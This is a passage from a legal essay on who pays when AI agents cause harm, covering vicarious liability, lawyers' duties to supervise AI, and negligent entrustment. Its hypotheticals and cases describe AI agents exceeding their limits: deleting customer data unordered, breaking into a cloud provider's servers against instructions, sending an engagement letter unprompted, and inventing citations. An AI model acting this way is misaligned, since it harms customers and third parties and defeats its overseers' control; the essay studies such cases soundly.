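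However, a judgment-proof employee has committed a tort and lacks the money to pay for it, whereas an AI system cannot commit a tort. Unless the law sets a standard for the system's conduct, its principal might have to pay for every harm it causes, including harm for which a careful human employee would not have been liable. That would be harsher than the rule employers face today. Lior also argues that victims cannot protect themselves from AI agents, which is often true of a pedestrian but less true of a business that could have backed up its data. A court could account for this by reducing the victim's damages for contributory negligence, which the taskforce accepts as a partial defense in AI cases.

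To supply the missing tort, Huberman (2021) proposes in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* that courts treat an autonomous machine as capable of wrongful conduct. They would explain its behavior as if it had beliefs and aims, which philosophers call taking the intentional stance. The machine would be a "pure legal agent", able to act for someone else in law without having rights or duties of its own. Its deployer would be liable for tortious harm the machine causes in the course of its deployment, a requirement that takes the place of "scope of employment".

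Huberman wants to preserve the idea that tort law corrects wrongs, which a duty to pay for all accidents would not do. To the same end, Huberman rejects comparing self-driving cars to explosives or wild animals, because a self-driving car may be safer than the human driver it replaces. The theory concerns physical machines that injure people or damage property, so it needs some adaptation for an agent that deletes data or causes financial loss.

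*Tort Law and AI* (2024), a chapter in a handbook edited by Ernest Lim and Phillip Morgan, instead proposes a form of statutory vicarious liability for AI in commercial settings. Its reason is that tort law should be "tech-impartial", meaning that it should neither encourage nor discourage a new technology that carries the same risk as the old one. The chapter also argues that victims should keep the rights they had when humans did the work.

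This is the most practical of the proposals. An English judge who wanted to extend vicarious liability to AI would first have to find that there was a tort even though no person had committed one, while Parliament could enact the rule directly. A statute could tell courts to ask whether a human employee would have been liable for the same act in the same job, which would cover careless errors but not accidents that no reasonable worker could have avoided. It could also settle how to judge an agent that is faster than any human but makes mistakes no human would make, since the comparison with an employee gives little help there. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, has more faith in existing doctrines because they are inherently flexible. The taskforce also thinks the common law is flexible, but it would not extend vicarious liability this far.

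### Control over an autonomous agent

A statute would also have to meet an objection about control. Employers are liable for workers they control, but people buy AI agents so they don't have to control each step. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes the legal scholar Matthew Oliver's warning that, if control decides liability, an operator could avoid liability by failing to control its AI. Kolt calls this the naive application of agency law and adds that everyone involved in designing and running an agent could point to its autonomy to escape responsibility.

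The warning is a good reason not to measure control by how often someone intervened. Under the Restatement, a right to control the work is enough, so an employer remains responsible for a driver even if it never checks on him. A company that sets an agent's permissions, can read its logs and can stop it has that right even if it leaves the agent alone for weeks.

Scholars disagree about whether agency law is the right framework. Kolt finds an apparent consensus that AI agents are not legal agents under the common law, and uses agency law only as a source of ideas. Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, thinks the agency relationship is actively unhelpful for highly autonomous systems because it presumes that the AI itself bears some responsibility. Matthew Scherer takes the opposite view, arguing that agency law has always dealt with agents who have intelligence and discretion, including those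 who act against their instructions.

Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, in *Responsible AI Agents* (2025), argue that AI agents should not become legal persons, however closely they resemble human agents, and that humans are responsible for what the agents do. They are fairly hopeful that agents can be controlled, because the other software an agent deals with can restrict what it does. An airline's booking system, for example, can refuse a request that lacks the right permission. Such limits are a reason to hold a company responsible for the access it grants, but they do not establish that the company should pay when the access was reasonable and the agent misused it.

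Kolt would divide liability according to each party's ability to prevent harm and its resources to remedy it. Relevant evidence would include a party's access to safety tests and its power to alter the agent. Kolt also finds useful rules in the Restatement, which makes a principal liable for an agent's torts that the principal authorized or ratified, and for the principal's own negligence in selecting or supervising the agent. But because AI agents are so unpredictable, Kolt doubts whether liability for negligence should be limited to foreseeable harm. Agency law also expects more care from agents with special skills, which Kolt considers a difficulty in applying it to AI. If the law held specialized AI agents to a higher standard than general ones, large developers might leave the specialized market to smaller companies with fewer resources for safety.

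More than one company may control an AI agent at once. English courts deal with a similar problem when one business lends a worker to another. In *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins & Griffith* (1947), a harbor authority hired out a crane with its driver, who carelessly injured someone. The authority remained liable because the hirer could tell the driver what to lift but not how to work the crane. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), the Court of Appeal held two businesses liable for the same worker because both were entitled to control him. A similar rule could make a developer and a deployer share liability for an AI agent. The developer resembles the harbor authority because it largely determines how the agent works, while the deployer decides what the agent works on.

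### A supervisor is not the employer

All of these proposals put liability on whoever uses, deploys or controls the agent. In a business this should mean the company, not the manager who approved the agent on its behalf. The law on human workers has made that distinction for more than two centuries.

In *Stone v Cartwright* (1795), the manager of a coal mine hired and dismissed the miners for its owner. Their work damaged the plaintiff's property, and the plaintiff sued the manager. The court rejected the claim because a victim could sue only the person who did the damage or the owner that person worked for, and the manager was neither. Although he had chosen the miners and could give them orders, he was a servant of the same owner and did not take the mine's profits.

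The modern rule is similar. Under section 358 of the Restatement (Second) of Agency (1958), an agent is not liable for the conduct of the principal's other agents unless the agent was at fault in appointing, supervising or cooperating with them. The US Supreme Court applied the same principle in *Meyer v. Holley* (2003), in which a couple alleged that a real estate salesman had discriminated against them because of their race and sued both the real estate company and its president. The Court held that the company was the salesman's employer and that ordinary vicarious liability did not extend to its president, even though he owned it.

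A supervisor is still liable for his or her own torts. A foreman who orders a worker to dump waste in a neighbor's field takes part in the wrong and cannot escape liability by blaming the worker or the company. It therefore matters what an approver signed off on. Somebody who approves deleting a particular file, knowing that it belongs to a customer who wants to keep it, has personally authorized the harmful act. Somebody who approves using an agent for maintenance has authorized the agent's work in general, and a claimant would have to show that this decision was itself careless.

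If Dana had supervised a human engineer who deleted the data, she would not have been vicariously liable for the engineer. She should not be worse off because her employer gave the engineer's job to an AI agent. A statute that applied vicarious liability to AI agents should therefore name the enterprise as the employer and say that approval alone does not make an individual the employer.

### When the employer can recover from the employee

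An employee whom the victim doesn't sue may still face a claim from the employer. In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), a truck driver carelessly reversed into his own father, who worked with him. The company was vicariously liable, and its insurer paid the father. The insurer then sued the son in the company's name. By three votes to two, the House of Lords held that the son had broken an implied term of his employment contract requiring him to take reasonable care, and had to reimburse the company.

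The decision was unpopular because it allowed an insurer to take money from a worker whose employer had paid for insurance against that kind of accident. British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims unless there was evidence of collusion or willful misconduct. In *Morris v Ford Motor Company* (1973), a cleaning contractor that had reimbursed Ford tried to recover the money from Ford's careless employee, and the Court of Appeal refused to allow it. But *Lister* remains good law, and the insurers' agreement does not bind an employer that wants to sue.

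American employers have a similar right at common law but seldom use it. Some states protect employees further. Section 2802 of the California Labor Code, for example, requires employers to indemnify employees for necessary losses they incur as a direct result of doing their jobs.

Under *Lister*, a company can recover from an employee only if the employee breached a duty. If a new statute made the company pay for an AI agent's mistake and no employee had been careless, the company would have nobody to sue under *Lister*. It could still discipline or dismiss the approver, subject to employment law. If companies don't bring these lawsuits, dismissal may be the more serious consequence for a manager.

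### Deciding Dana's case

Dana approved the agent that deleted a customer's data and caused a loss of $200,000. Under the employee analogy, her company should pay. The agent was doing routine maintenance for the company when it deleted the data, so the deletion was within the scope of its work even though nobody had ordered it. Whether the company would be liable without being at fault itself depends on whether a careful engineer could have made the same mistake. Deleting live customer data during a routine job would usually suggest that an engineer had been careless.

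Under present English law, the company is not vicariously liable for the agent. It probably owes the customer no non-delegable duty either, because a business that buys software services is not in its supplier's care the way a patient is in a hospital's. The customer must therefore rely on its contract or prove that the company or a human employee was negligent. The company would be vicariously liable for the employee's negligence, so a customer with a weak contract has a reason to accuse Dana of negligence even if it never expects her to pay.

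The accusation would be hard to sustain, because the customer's loss is mainly financial and English courts are reluctant to hold employees personally liable for financial losses to their employer's customers. In *Williams v Natural Life Health Foods* (1998), the House of Lords refused to hold a managing director liable for his company's careless financial projections, because he had not personally assumed responsibility to the customers who relied on them. An employee's signature can sometimes make a difference. In *Merrett v Babb* (2001), a surveyor who signed a house valuation for his employer was personally liable to the buyer after the employer became bankrupt. But that buyer had relied on the surveyor's professional judgment about the particular house, whereas Dana's form was not advice to the customer, who never saw it.

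Dana should therefore owe the customer nothing. If she approved the agent carelessly, her employer may have a claim against her under *Lister*, but it would have to prove that she fell below the standard of a reasonable engineering manager with the same information. The employer's own conduct would weaken its claim, because it chose to record the decision on a single page and may not have given her any test results to read.

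The analogy applies less clearly to Alice, whose personal assistant broke into a cloud provider's servers. *Tort Law and AI* confines its proposal to commercial settings, and Diamantis writes about corporations, so neither would make her pay. Lior's human principal and Huberman's "human or corporate deployers" could include her. The agent was also pursuing her goal, as the bus driver in *Limpus* was pursuing his employer's, which would bring the break-in within the scope of its work. But the reasons for making an employer pay hardly apply to her. She earned no profit from the agent, could not test it, and had no customers to pass insurance costs on to. Company Y is much closer to an employer, because it supplied the assistant as a business and could have limited what the assistant could do.

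## The view that an AI agent is like a paralegal or trainee who must be supervised

A lawyer who gives work to a paralegal must take reasonable steps to see that the paralegal does it properly. Several bar associations want lawyers to supervise AI agents in much the same way, and the idea could extend to anyone who uses an agent. The main obstacle to vicarious liability is that an AI agent cannot commit a tort for which an employer could be liable. A duty to supervise avoids this obstacle because a supervisor who breaches it is personally at fault, whether a person or a program did the work.

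The duty also falls on someone who can often prevent the harm. A supervising lawyer knows the client, chooses what to delegate and can read the result before it leaves the office. The care required depends on the risk, so a routine letter needs less checking than a court filing. But victims recover nothing from a supervisor who took reasonable care, however serious the harm.

### Rules 5.1 and 5.3

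American lawyers have the most detailed rules on supervision. The American Bar Association (ABA), a national lawyers' organization, publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct. States adopt them with changes, and lawyers who break the state versions risk a reprimand, suspension or disbarment. The ABA's *Rule 5.1* (2019) covers the supervision of other lawyers, and *Rule 5.3* covers the supervision of people who are not lawyers, such as paralegals and secretaries. Both rules have the same three-part structure.

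Suppose a paralegal emails a client's confidential settlement figure to the other side by mistake. Rule 5.3(a) requires the firm's partners and other managing lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm has measures giving "reasonable assurance" of proper conduct. A firm that trains its staff in confidentiality and has a procedure for checking sensitive emails has probably complied, even though this email went out.

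Paragraph (b) requires the lawyer who directly supervises the paralegal to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the paralegal's conduct is compatible with the lawyer's own professional obligations. Giving clear instructions and checking the paralegal's early work might be enough, but handing the whole file to a new paralegal and leaving on vacation would not be.

Paragraph (c) also makes a lawyer responsible for the paralegal's conduct itself if the lawyer ordered it, or ratified it while knowing specifically what the paralegal did. A managing lawyer or direct supervisor is also responsible if they knew of the conduct in time to avoid or reduce its consequences and failed to take reasonable action. A supervisor who hears about the email a minute later and doesn't ask the recipient to delete it would be responsible. The Model Rules define knowledge as actual knowledge, which a tribunal may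 infer from the circumstances. A supervisor who merely should have found out isn't responsible under paragraph (c) but may have breached paragraph (b).

Responsibility under these rules is therefore personal and depends on fault. An official comment on Rule 5.1 confirms that lawyers otherwise have no disciplinary liability for the conduct of partners or subordinates. The rules govern discipline, so breaking one does not automatically give a client a claim for damages, though a court may treat it as evidence of negligence. The firm can still be vicariously liable for the paralegal's mistake.

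If paragraph (c) applied to AI agents, an approver's responsibility would depend heavily on how broad the sign-off was. An approver who reads a proposed action and authorizes it has ordered that action and should answer for it. An approver who granted a standing permission or approved the agent's deployment would usually answer only for failing to make reasonable efforts.

### How bar associations extend the rules to AI

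Rule 5.3 refers to a "nonlawyer" and to "the person's conduct", terms that do not naturally describe software. In 2012 the ABA changed the rule's title from "Nonlawyer Assistants" to "Nonlawyer Assistance" to make clear that it also covers outside services. The rule therefore covers the company that supplies an AI agent, but it is less clear that it covers the agent itself.

The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), its first ethics opinion on generative AI, applies professional conduct rules mainly to the people who use the technology. Managing lawyers should set clear policies on AI, and supervisors should make sure that lawyers and staff follow them. How much of the output a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has checked an AI tool's contract summaries against a sample of the contracts may not need to read them all. The opinion mostly concerns tools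 that produce text, which a lawyer can read before using.

The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026), a formal ethics opinion, deals with agents more directly. In its example, a lawyer gives an agent the goal of signing up a client, and the agent sends a prospective client an engagement letter without telling the lawyer. In Oregon, a lawyer-client relationship depends on what the client reasonably believes, so the letter might give the lawyer a client the lawyer never agreed to represent.

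The Oregon State Bar's opinion applies Rule 5.3 to the vendor. *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake*, a post on the Washington State Bar Association's NWSidebar blog, points out that the lawyer supervises the service provider and that the agent does not count as an "assistant". Lawyers might check the vendor's references, security policies and hiring practices. These checks help lawyers choose a vendor, but they don't stop an agent from sending the wrong letter. To prevent such errors, the Oregon State Bar considers it prudent to require a lawyer's approval for an agent's autonomous actions.

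Other states have also mostly relied on existing duties. In January 2026 Colorado became the first US jurisdiction to adopt ethics amendments specifically about AI, according to Colorado Lawyer's *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026). Under the amendments, a lawyer who uses technology "may be held accountable" for a resulting violation, but the wording leaves open when. Alabama's bar gives the example of a law firm's website chatbot that offers specific legal advice without a lawyer's review. The lawyer who deployed it may be responsible under several rules, including Rule 5.3, according to National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026). The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes one guideline on supervising nonlawyers, vendors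 and automated systems and a separate one on agentic AI.

### California's guidance and its critics

California has given the most detailed description of what supervising an agent involves. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tells lawyers not to let agents give legal advice or prepare and file pleadings without meaningful supervision and review. Lawyers should understand when an agent may act without prompting and what data it can access. They must provide more oversight the more autonomy it has. They should also reassess the agent periodically, because updates can change how it behaves.

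A footnote bases this duty to supervise "technological agents" on the duty of competence in Rule 1.1, while the guidance on Rules 5.1 and 5.3 concerns the people who use AI. Rule 1.1 has no equivalent of paragraph (c), which limits a supervisor's responsibility for somebody else's conduct, and the guidance makes a lawyer "fully responsible" for work produced with AI. In principle, a lawyer could therefore be responsible for an agent's mistake in circumstances where they would not be responsible for a paralegal's. In practice, California disciplines lawyers under Rule 1.1 only for intentional, reckless, grossly negligent or repeated failures, so a single ordinary mistake would not usually be enough.

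In August 2025 the California Supreme Court told the State Bar to consider putting its AI guidance into the formal rules and to look at agentic AI in particular. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would mostly add to the official comments. Managing lawyers would need policies on AI, and lawyers would have to instruct and supervise nonlawyer assistants in their use of technology. A second round of public comment closed in August 2026.

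In *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*, Stephens (2026) objects that the proposals never mention agentic AI and that Rules 5.1 and 5.3 were designed for human subordinates. If an agent analyzes data overnight, it is unclear which lawyer is supervising it. Verifying its work is also difficult, because checking only the final document may miss an error in an earlier step, while checking every step means redoing the work. Stephens, who works for Steno, a company that sells services to lawyers, also worries that strict rules will make agents uneconomic.

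This dilemma is partly false, because a partner who supervises a junior lawyer doesn't retrace every step either. The partner looks up the important authorities, asks about anything odd and spends more time on the riskier parts. Neither supervision rule imposes strict liability, although Stephens also raises the possibility of a partner being strictly liable for every decision an agent makes.

Stephens quotes an early draft that required lawyers to verify any output. In June, the State Bar's drafting committee replaced this with a duty to exercise professional judgment over "all aspects" of the technology's use. In *Supplemental Public Comment on COPRAC's June 2026 Modified AI Rule Proposals* (2026), Morris, a Los Angeles lawyer, warns that those words could cover hidden computations that no lawyer can meaningfully inspect. Morris would limit the duty to material aspects and make the amount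 of review depend on the agent's autonomy, its access and the consequences of an error. A lawyer would approve filings, advice and other consequential actions beforehand.

Morris would also divide supervision within a firm. Individual lawyers could reasonably rely on tools the firm had approved unless they saw warning signs, while managers would be responsible for vetting the vendor, configuring the agent and monitoring it. This division is sensible because a junior lawyer can notice that a letter is wrong but usually can't test the agent or change what it can access.

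Meanwhile the legislature passed its own statute, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), an attorney "shall not delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence". In *California SB 574* (2026), Artificial Lawyer calls this a hard prohibition, not a requirement to supervise, and fears that it could extend to drafting advice or communicating with clients. In *SB 574 Advances* (2026), the law firm Farella Braun + Martel predicts little change in practice. Carolino's *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* (2026) reports the law firm Holland & Knight's view that AI may still help with research and drafting as long as attorneys remain responsible for the legal judgment.

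The milder reading is more convincing because the same section also regulates attorneys who use AI "to assist in the practice of law", and it would have little to regulate if all such assistance were forbidden. For citations in court filings, however, the statute requires more than supervision. A responsible attorney must personally verify each one, even if it came from a paralegal or another lawyer, as Holland & Knight notes.

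### Sanctions for lawyers who did not check

Courts had begun punishing lawyers for unchecked AI work well before California legislated. In *Garner v. Kadince* (2025), an unlicensed recent law graduate used ChatGPT to draft a petition to the Utah Court of Appeals. The petition cited a case that did not exist, and Richard Bednar, the lawyer who signed it, had not checked it. The court ordered Bednar to pay the other side's legal fees for the petition, refund the client's fees for it and donate $1,000 to a legal charity. The firm had no AI policy at the time, and the graduate lost the job.

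In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a lawyer at Morgan & Morgan used the firm's in-house AI system to prepare motions in a case about a hoverboard fire. Eight of the nine cases cited did not exist. The federal court in Wyoming fined the lawyer $3,000 and removed him from the case. It also fined two colleagues $1,000 each, because their signatures were on the motions and they had not read them. Trusting another lawyer did not excuse them, since each had a duty to make a reasonable inquiry before signing.

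The penalties were heavier in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025). Matthew Reeves, a partner at the law firm Butler Snow, used ChatGPT to add citations to two motions in a case about violence in an Alabama prison. Some of the citations were invented. Neither the fellow partner who signed the motions nor William Lunsford, who led their practice group and whose name appeared on both, had checked them. The judge publicly reprimanded all three lawyers, disqualified them from the case and referred them to the state bar. They also had to give a copy of the order to their other clients and to the judges in their other cases. The judge did not sanction the firm, finding that it had acted reasonably to prevent such misconduct.

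In England, *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) concerned Sarah Forey, a very junior barrister who cited five nonexistent cases in a homelessness claim. An earlier judge had ordered Forey and the law center that instructed her to pay £2,000 each. The Divisional Court thought her conduct could justify contempt proceedings but decided not to start them, partly because of her inexperience. It also thought questions remained unanswered about the people who had trained and supervised her, allocated her work and signed off her pupillage, the apprenticeship for new barristers. The court referred Forey and the law center's solicitor to their regulators. It added that judges in future cases would ask whether heads of chambers and managing partners had taken effective measures.

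These decisions support the supervision view, since senior people who never touched the AI system were still held to a duty of their own. However, they all concern a finished document and an error that anyone could have found by looking up a case. They are good authority for blaming a person who signs a specific document without reading it, but a manager who approves an agent for months of future work has no such document to check.

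They also differ on whether the organization should share the penalty. Butler Snow avoided a penalty because its precautions were reasonable, which resembles paragraph (a) of the supervision rules. Section 128.7 of California's Code of Civil Procedure, as reproduced by GovBuddy, is closer to vicarious liability because it makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' and employees' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional.

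### Mazur and work done under supervision

English courts have recently had to decide how much legal work an unlicensed person may do under supervision. In *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys*, Charles Russell Speechlys claimed unpaid legal fees through another law firm, whose employee ran the case without a practising certificate. In September 2025 the High Court held that such an employee could support a solicitor but could not conduct litigation, even under a solicitor's supervision. Many firms had organized their work on the assumption that supervised employees could conduct litigation.

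CILEX, the professional body for legal executives, appealed, and in March 2026 the Court of Appeal reversed the ruling. An employee without a license may carry out litigation tasks on a solicitor's behalf if the solicitor keeps responsibility for them and supervises properly. The supervision required depends on the circumstances. Some tasks need the solicitor's approval in advance, while regularly checking a sample may be enough for routine work.

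The case concerned human staff, and an AI agent is not a person to whom a solicitor can delegate in the same legal sense. The Court of Appeal's approach would still apply to AI agents fairly easily. Under that approach, a supervisor can remain responsible without reading everything. This resembles the arrangement at Dayos, the Singapore company that requires an engineer's approval for riskier repairs and samples the routine ones. The solicitor must also have actual control, so a name on a letterhead would not be enough.

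### Trainee doctors and learner drivers

Trainees do work they aren't yet competent to do, because that is the only way to learn it. Tort law doesn't make the public bear the losses caused by their inexperience. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), Lavinia Weston was taking her third driving lesson from a friend, Eric Nettleship. She failed to straighten the wheel after a turn, and although he grabbed the handbrake and reached for the wheel, the car hit a lamp post, breaking his kneecap. The Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a competent, experienced driver. It also halved his damages because he had shared control of the car.

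*Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1986) applied a similar standard in a hospital. A junior doctor looking after a premature baby put a catheter into a vein instead of an artery, so a monitor gave misleadingly low oxygen readings and the baby received too much oxygen. The junior doctor asked the registrar, a more senior doctor, to check the catheter's position on an X-ray. The registrar missed the error and later repeated it, and the baby became almost blind.

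The Court of Appeal held that the standard of care depends on the post a doctor fills, not on the doctor's experience. The junior had met that standard by asking for help, but the registrar had been negligent. One judge added that a health authority might be directly liable if it failed to provide sufficiently skilled doctors. The House of Lords later ordered a new trial on causation, because the extra oxygen was only one of several possible causes of the blindness.

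These cases suggest that "the agent was new" should not be a defense. A company that uses an AI agent for work that normally requires an engineer's skill should arrange for the work to meet that standard. *Wilsher* also shows that responsibility can move to a supervisor when a subordinate asks for help. An approver who receives a request to delete forty files is in the registrar's position and may be negligent for approving it without checking properly. But if the company knows that the approver has no time to consider the agent's request carefully, the request should not protect the company the way the junior's question protected him.

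American courts have disagreed about when senior doctors are liable for the mistakes of hospital staff who assist them. In *McConnell v. Williams* (1949), an obstetrician asked an intern to put silver nitrate in a newborn's eyes to prevent infection. The intern used too much, and the child lost the sight of one eye. The hospital employed the intern, but Pennsylvania's Supreme Court allowed a claim against the obstetrician, comparing a surgeon in an operating room to the captain of a ship. Other courts, including the Texas Supreme Court in 1977, rejected a special "captain of the ship" rule for surgeons.

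A supervising doctor can also be liable for their own carelessness. In *Mozingo v. Pitt County Memorial Hospital* (1992), a doctor was on call at home while residents, who are doctors in specialist training, delivered a baby, who suffered serious injuries. North Carolina's Supreme Court held that the doctor owed the patients a duty to supervise the residents with reasonable care, rejecting his argument that he had no relationship with the patients until the residents called him. An expert thought he should have telephoned at the start of his shift to ask who was in labor. Being available was not necessarily enough, and it might not be enough for an approver to wait for an AI agent to raise a problem.

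### How trainees earn autonomy

Doctors in training gain independence as they become more competent. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education, which accredits American residency programs, recognizes three levels of supervision. Under direct supervision, the senior doctor is normally with the resident and the patient. Under indirect supervision, the senior doctor is elsewhere but immediately available. Under oversight, the senior doctor reviews the care afterwards and gives feedback. First-year residents start with direct supervision.

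Many programs make this decision separately for each task. Olle ten Cate, a Dutch education researcher, proposed in 2005 that supervisors ask whether they would trust a trainee with a particular "entrustable professional activity", such as admitting a patient or performing a routine delivery. A resident may be ready to admit patients alone but still need help with a delivery. An approver could treat an agent the same way, allowing it to reset passwords unattended before letting it work with customer data.

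It is hard to decide how much evidence is enough. Suppose an agent completes *n* similar tasks without a serious error. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of this record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives a standard upper limit for *p* of roughly 3/*n*. Thirty clean tasks are therefore compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%, and it takes about 3,000 to lower the limit to 0.1%. At that rate, an agent performing 10,000 tasks a month would still make about ten serious errors a month.

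Supervisors usually relax their supervision of a resident before seeing 3,000 deliveries. They rely on other evidence, such as whether the resident can explain a decision and notices when a case is unusual. A company, however, can test an agent on thousands of cases without endangering anybody. But the calculation assumes that the later tasks resemble the earlier ones and that the agent stays the same. A developer's update can change the agent overnight, so the State Bar of California's advice to reassess agents periodically is especially important.

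### Where an agent differs from a trainee

A trainee has personal reasons to be careful. A junior doctor can lose a license, a reference or a career through careless work, and the graduate in *Garner* lost a job. An AI agent has no license or salary to lose. A company can protect itself from further errors by withdrawing the agent's permissions or replacing it, but there is little reason to expect that prospect to make the agent more careful, as it might an employee.

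Supervisors can also question a trainee to find out what the trainee understands. A resident who can't say why a patient needs a drug, for example, may not understand the treatment. An agent can explain its actions too, but the explanation may not reflect why it acted. However, a company can keep a complete record of the agent's actions, which most supervisors don't have for a human. That record may be better evidence of what happened than of whether the agent will behave well next time.

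Good trainees know when to call for help, and under *Wilsher* doing so counts in their favor. Alice relied on her agent to do the same, but it broke into Z's servers despite her instruction to consult her first. A hospital would put a resident who ignored such an instruction back under direct supervision. Alice had no warning that her agent would do this and no comparable way to train it.

The two differ most in how they learn from correction. A resident who is told why something was an error will usually remember. A user's correction to an AI agent may affect the rest of the session, and some products save notes for later sessions, but usually only the developer can make a lasting change to the underlying model.

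The analogy therefore describes the supervisor's duties better than it describes the agent. It makes sense to choose suitable work for software, limit its access, test it before granting more freedom and review its results. There is less reason to expect an agent to become more trustworthy under supervision, as a trainee would. People also may not be able to catch an agent's errors reliably, and a duty of reasonable efforts should not require a supervisor to do what no reasonable person could.

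### Dana as a supervisor

Dana is an engineering manager, so the rules for lawyers could serve only as a model in her case. Under an equivalent of Rule 5.3(c), she would not be responsible for the deletion itself. She did not order or ratify it, and nothing suggests she knew about it in time to recover the data.

It is harder to say whether Dana made reasonable efforts to supervise. A manager would be careless to let a new engineer delete customer data on their first day with no backup and nobody checking, and an agent deserves no more trust than that engineer. Dana could have asked for a trial on a copy of the data, human approval for deletions, and proof that the backups worked. If she had the authority to insist on these precautions and never considered them, she did not make reasonable efforts. If the company's security team had set the permissions and told her that the agent had passed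 its tests, she could reasonably rely on the team, as Morris would allow individual lawyers to do.

Dana may not have been the agent's direct supervisor, because supervision continues for as long as the work does, and she signed one form some weeks before the deletion. If another engineer started the maintenance job and was supposed to watch it, the duty to supervise that job was mainly the engineer's. If nobody was supposed to watch it, the fault lies mostly with the managers who designed the process. A company that lets an agent into its production systems based on a one-page form will struggle to show that it had measures giving reasonable assurance about the agent's conduct.

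The customer would also have to prove that better supervision would have prevented the loss. A working backup would have prevented it, and a rule requiring approval for deletions probably would have too. But the lack of these safeguards is mostly a failure of the company's system, and the customer can claim against the company for it without showing that Dana was careless. The supervising doctor in *Mozingo* owed a duty to patients who risked physical injury, whereas Dana's customer suffered a mainly financial loss and never relied on her personally. She should not have to pay the $200,000. Her employer could fairly discipline her if she ignored an obvious danger she had the power to fix, but her signature alone would not prove that she did.

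## The view that authorizing an AI agent is like lending a car to an unfit driver

If a car owner hands the keys to a visibly drunk friend who then hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian can sue the owner as well as the driver. American lawyers call this claim negligent entrustment. The owner was careless in handing over the keys, so it doesn't matter where the owner was when the crash happened.

Someone who approves an AI agent may be in a similar position to the car's lender. A supervisor's duty continues as long as the work does, but the only important thing many approvers do is let the agent start. On this view, a court would judge that decision by what the approver knew, or should have known, at the time.

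### The four elements

The American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965) contains two versions of the rule. Under section 308, it is negligent to let someone use a thing or engage in an activity that you control if you know or should know that they are likely to create an unreasonable risk to others. Section 390 applies to anyone who supplies a thing to a person likely to misuse it because of "youth, inexperience, or otherwise". Section 19 of the Restatement (Third)'s volume on physical and emotional harm (2010) treats the same conduct as ordinary negligence, because a defendant's conduct may be careless if it "foreseeably combines with or permits the improper conduct of" someone else.

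A claimant must first show that the defendant controlled the thing, though the defendant need not have owned it. Under a comment to section 308, control means that the other person could use the thing only with the defendant's consent, and that the defendant had reason to believe that refusing would prevent the use. A manager who approved an AI agent had little control if refusing would only have sent the approval form to a more willing manager.

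The recipient must also be unfit for the particular use. A ten-year-old may be fit to ride a bicycle but not to drive a truck.

The defendant must have known of the unfitness or had constructive knowledge of it, which means that the law treats the defendant as having known. The two sections define constructive knowledge differently. Section 390 requires that the supplier at least had "reason to know", which means having information from which a reasonable person would infer the danger. Section 308 uses "should know", which also covers facts that a reasonable person would have found out by checking. An approver who never looked at an agent's test results might therefore have constructive knowledge of the danger under section 308 but not under section 390.

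Finally, the harm must result from the unfitness. If the drunk friend is waiting at a red light when another car rear-ends him, his drunkenness did not cause the collision, and the owner is not liable for lending him the car.

### Cases about knowledge

In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), a man who had been drinking whiskey and beer all day bought a rifle at a Florida store. The clerk could see signs that he was drunk without investigating, since his handwriting was so bad that the clerk had to fill out the purchase form again for him. The man then followed his former girlfriend, Deborah Kitchen, and shot her, leaving her quadriplegic. A jury found the store liable, and the Florida Supreme Court held that a seller could be liable under section 390 for selling a gun to a buyer it knew or should have known was drunk.

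*Osborn v. Hertz* (1988) reached the opposite result. Hertz rented a car in California to a sober customer with a valid license, who later got drunk and caused a crash. The state had previously suspended his license for drunk driving, but the Court of Appeal held that Hertz had no duty to look into his driving record. In *Flores v. Enterprise Rent-A-Car* (2010), the same court reached a similar result even though rental companies could by then search such records electronically, so the availability of information does not always mean that a defendant should have found it.

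English law has no separate tort of negligent entrustment, but ordinary negligence covers similar facts. Two cases about boys with guns are especially relevant to an AI agent that disobeys its instructions. In *Donaldson v McNiven* (1952), a father let his 13-year-old son keep an air rifle on condition that he never fired it outside the house. The boy broke the rule and injured a small child. The father was not liable, because he had taken reasonable care and had no reason to expect disobedience. In *Newton v Edgerley* (1959), a father let his 12-year-old son have a shotgun but forbade him to take it off the farm or use it when other children were around. The son did both, and another boy was shot. The father was liable because he should have realized that his son would be strongly tempted to disobey, and because he had not taught him how to handle the gun around other people.

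### Choosing someone for a job

Negligent selection is a closely related claim, which American courts usually call negligent hiring when it concerns an employee. Under section 7.05 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a principal is liable for harm caused by its own negligence in selecting, training, retaining or supervising an agent. The claim does not require the principal to hand over a dangerous object.

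In *Ponticas v. K.M.S. Investments* (1983), a company hired an apartment manager without discovering his record of violent crime, and gave him a passkey. He used it to enter a tenant's apartment and rape her. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company. It held that how much an employer must investigate depends on the risk an unfit employee in that job would pose to other people. An employer might need to ask little about a gardener, but must make a real inquiry before giving someone a passkey to people's homes.

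The apartment case is a better model than the car rental for a company that deploys an AI agent. Hertz dealt briefly with a stranger whose license showed that the state considered him fit to drive, whereas the apartment company chose one person for a continuing position of trust. No public authority licenses AI agents as competent engineers. Giving an agent credentials to production systems is like giving an employee a passkey, so a company should find out more about that agent than about one that only drafts meeting notes.

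### Owners who pay without being careless

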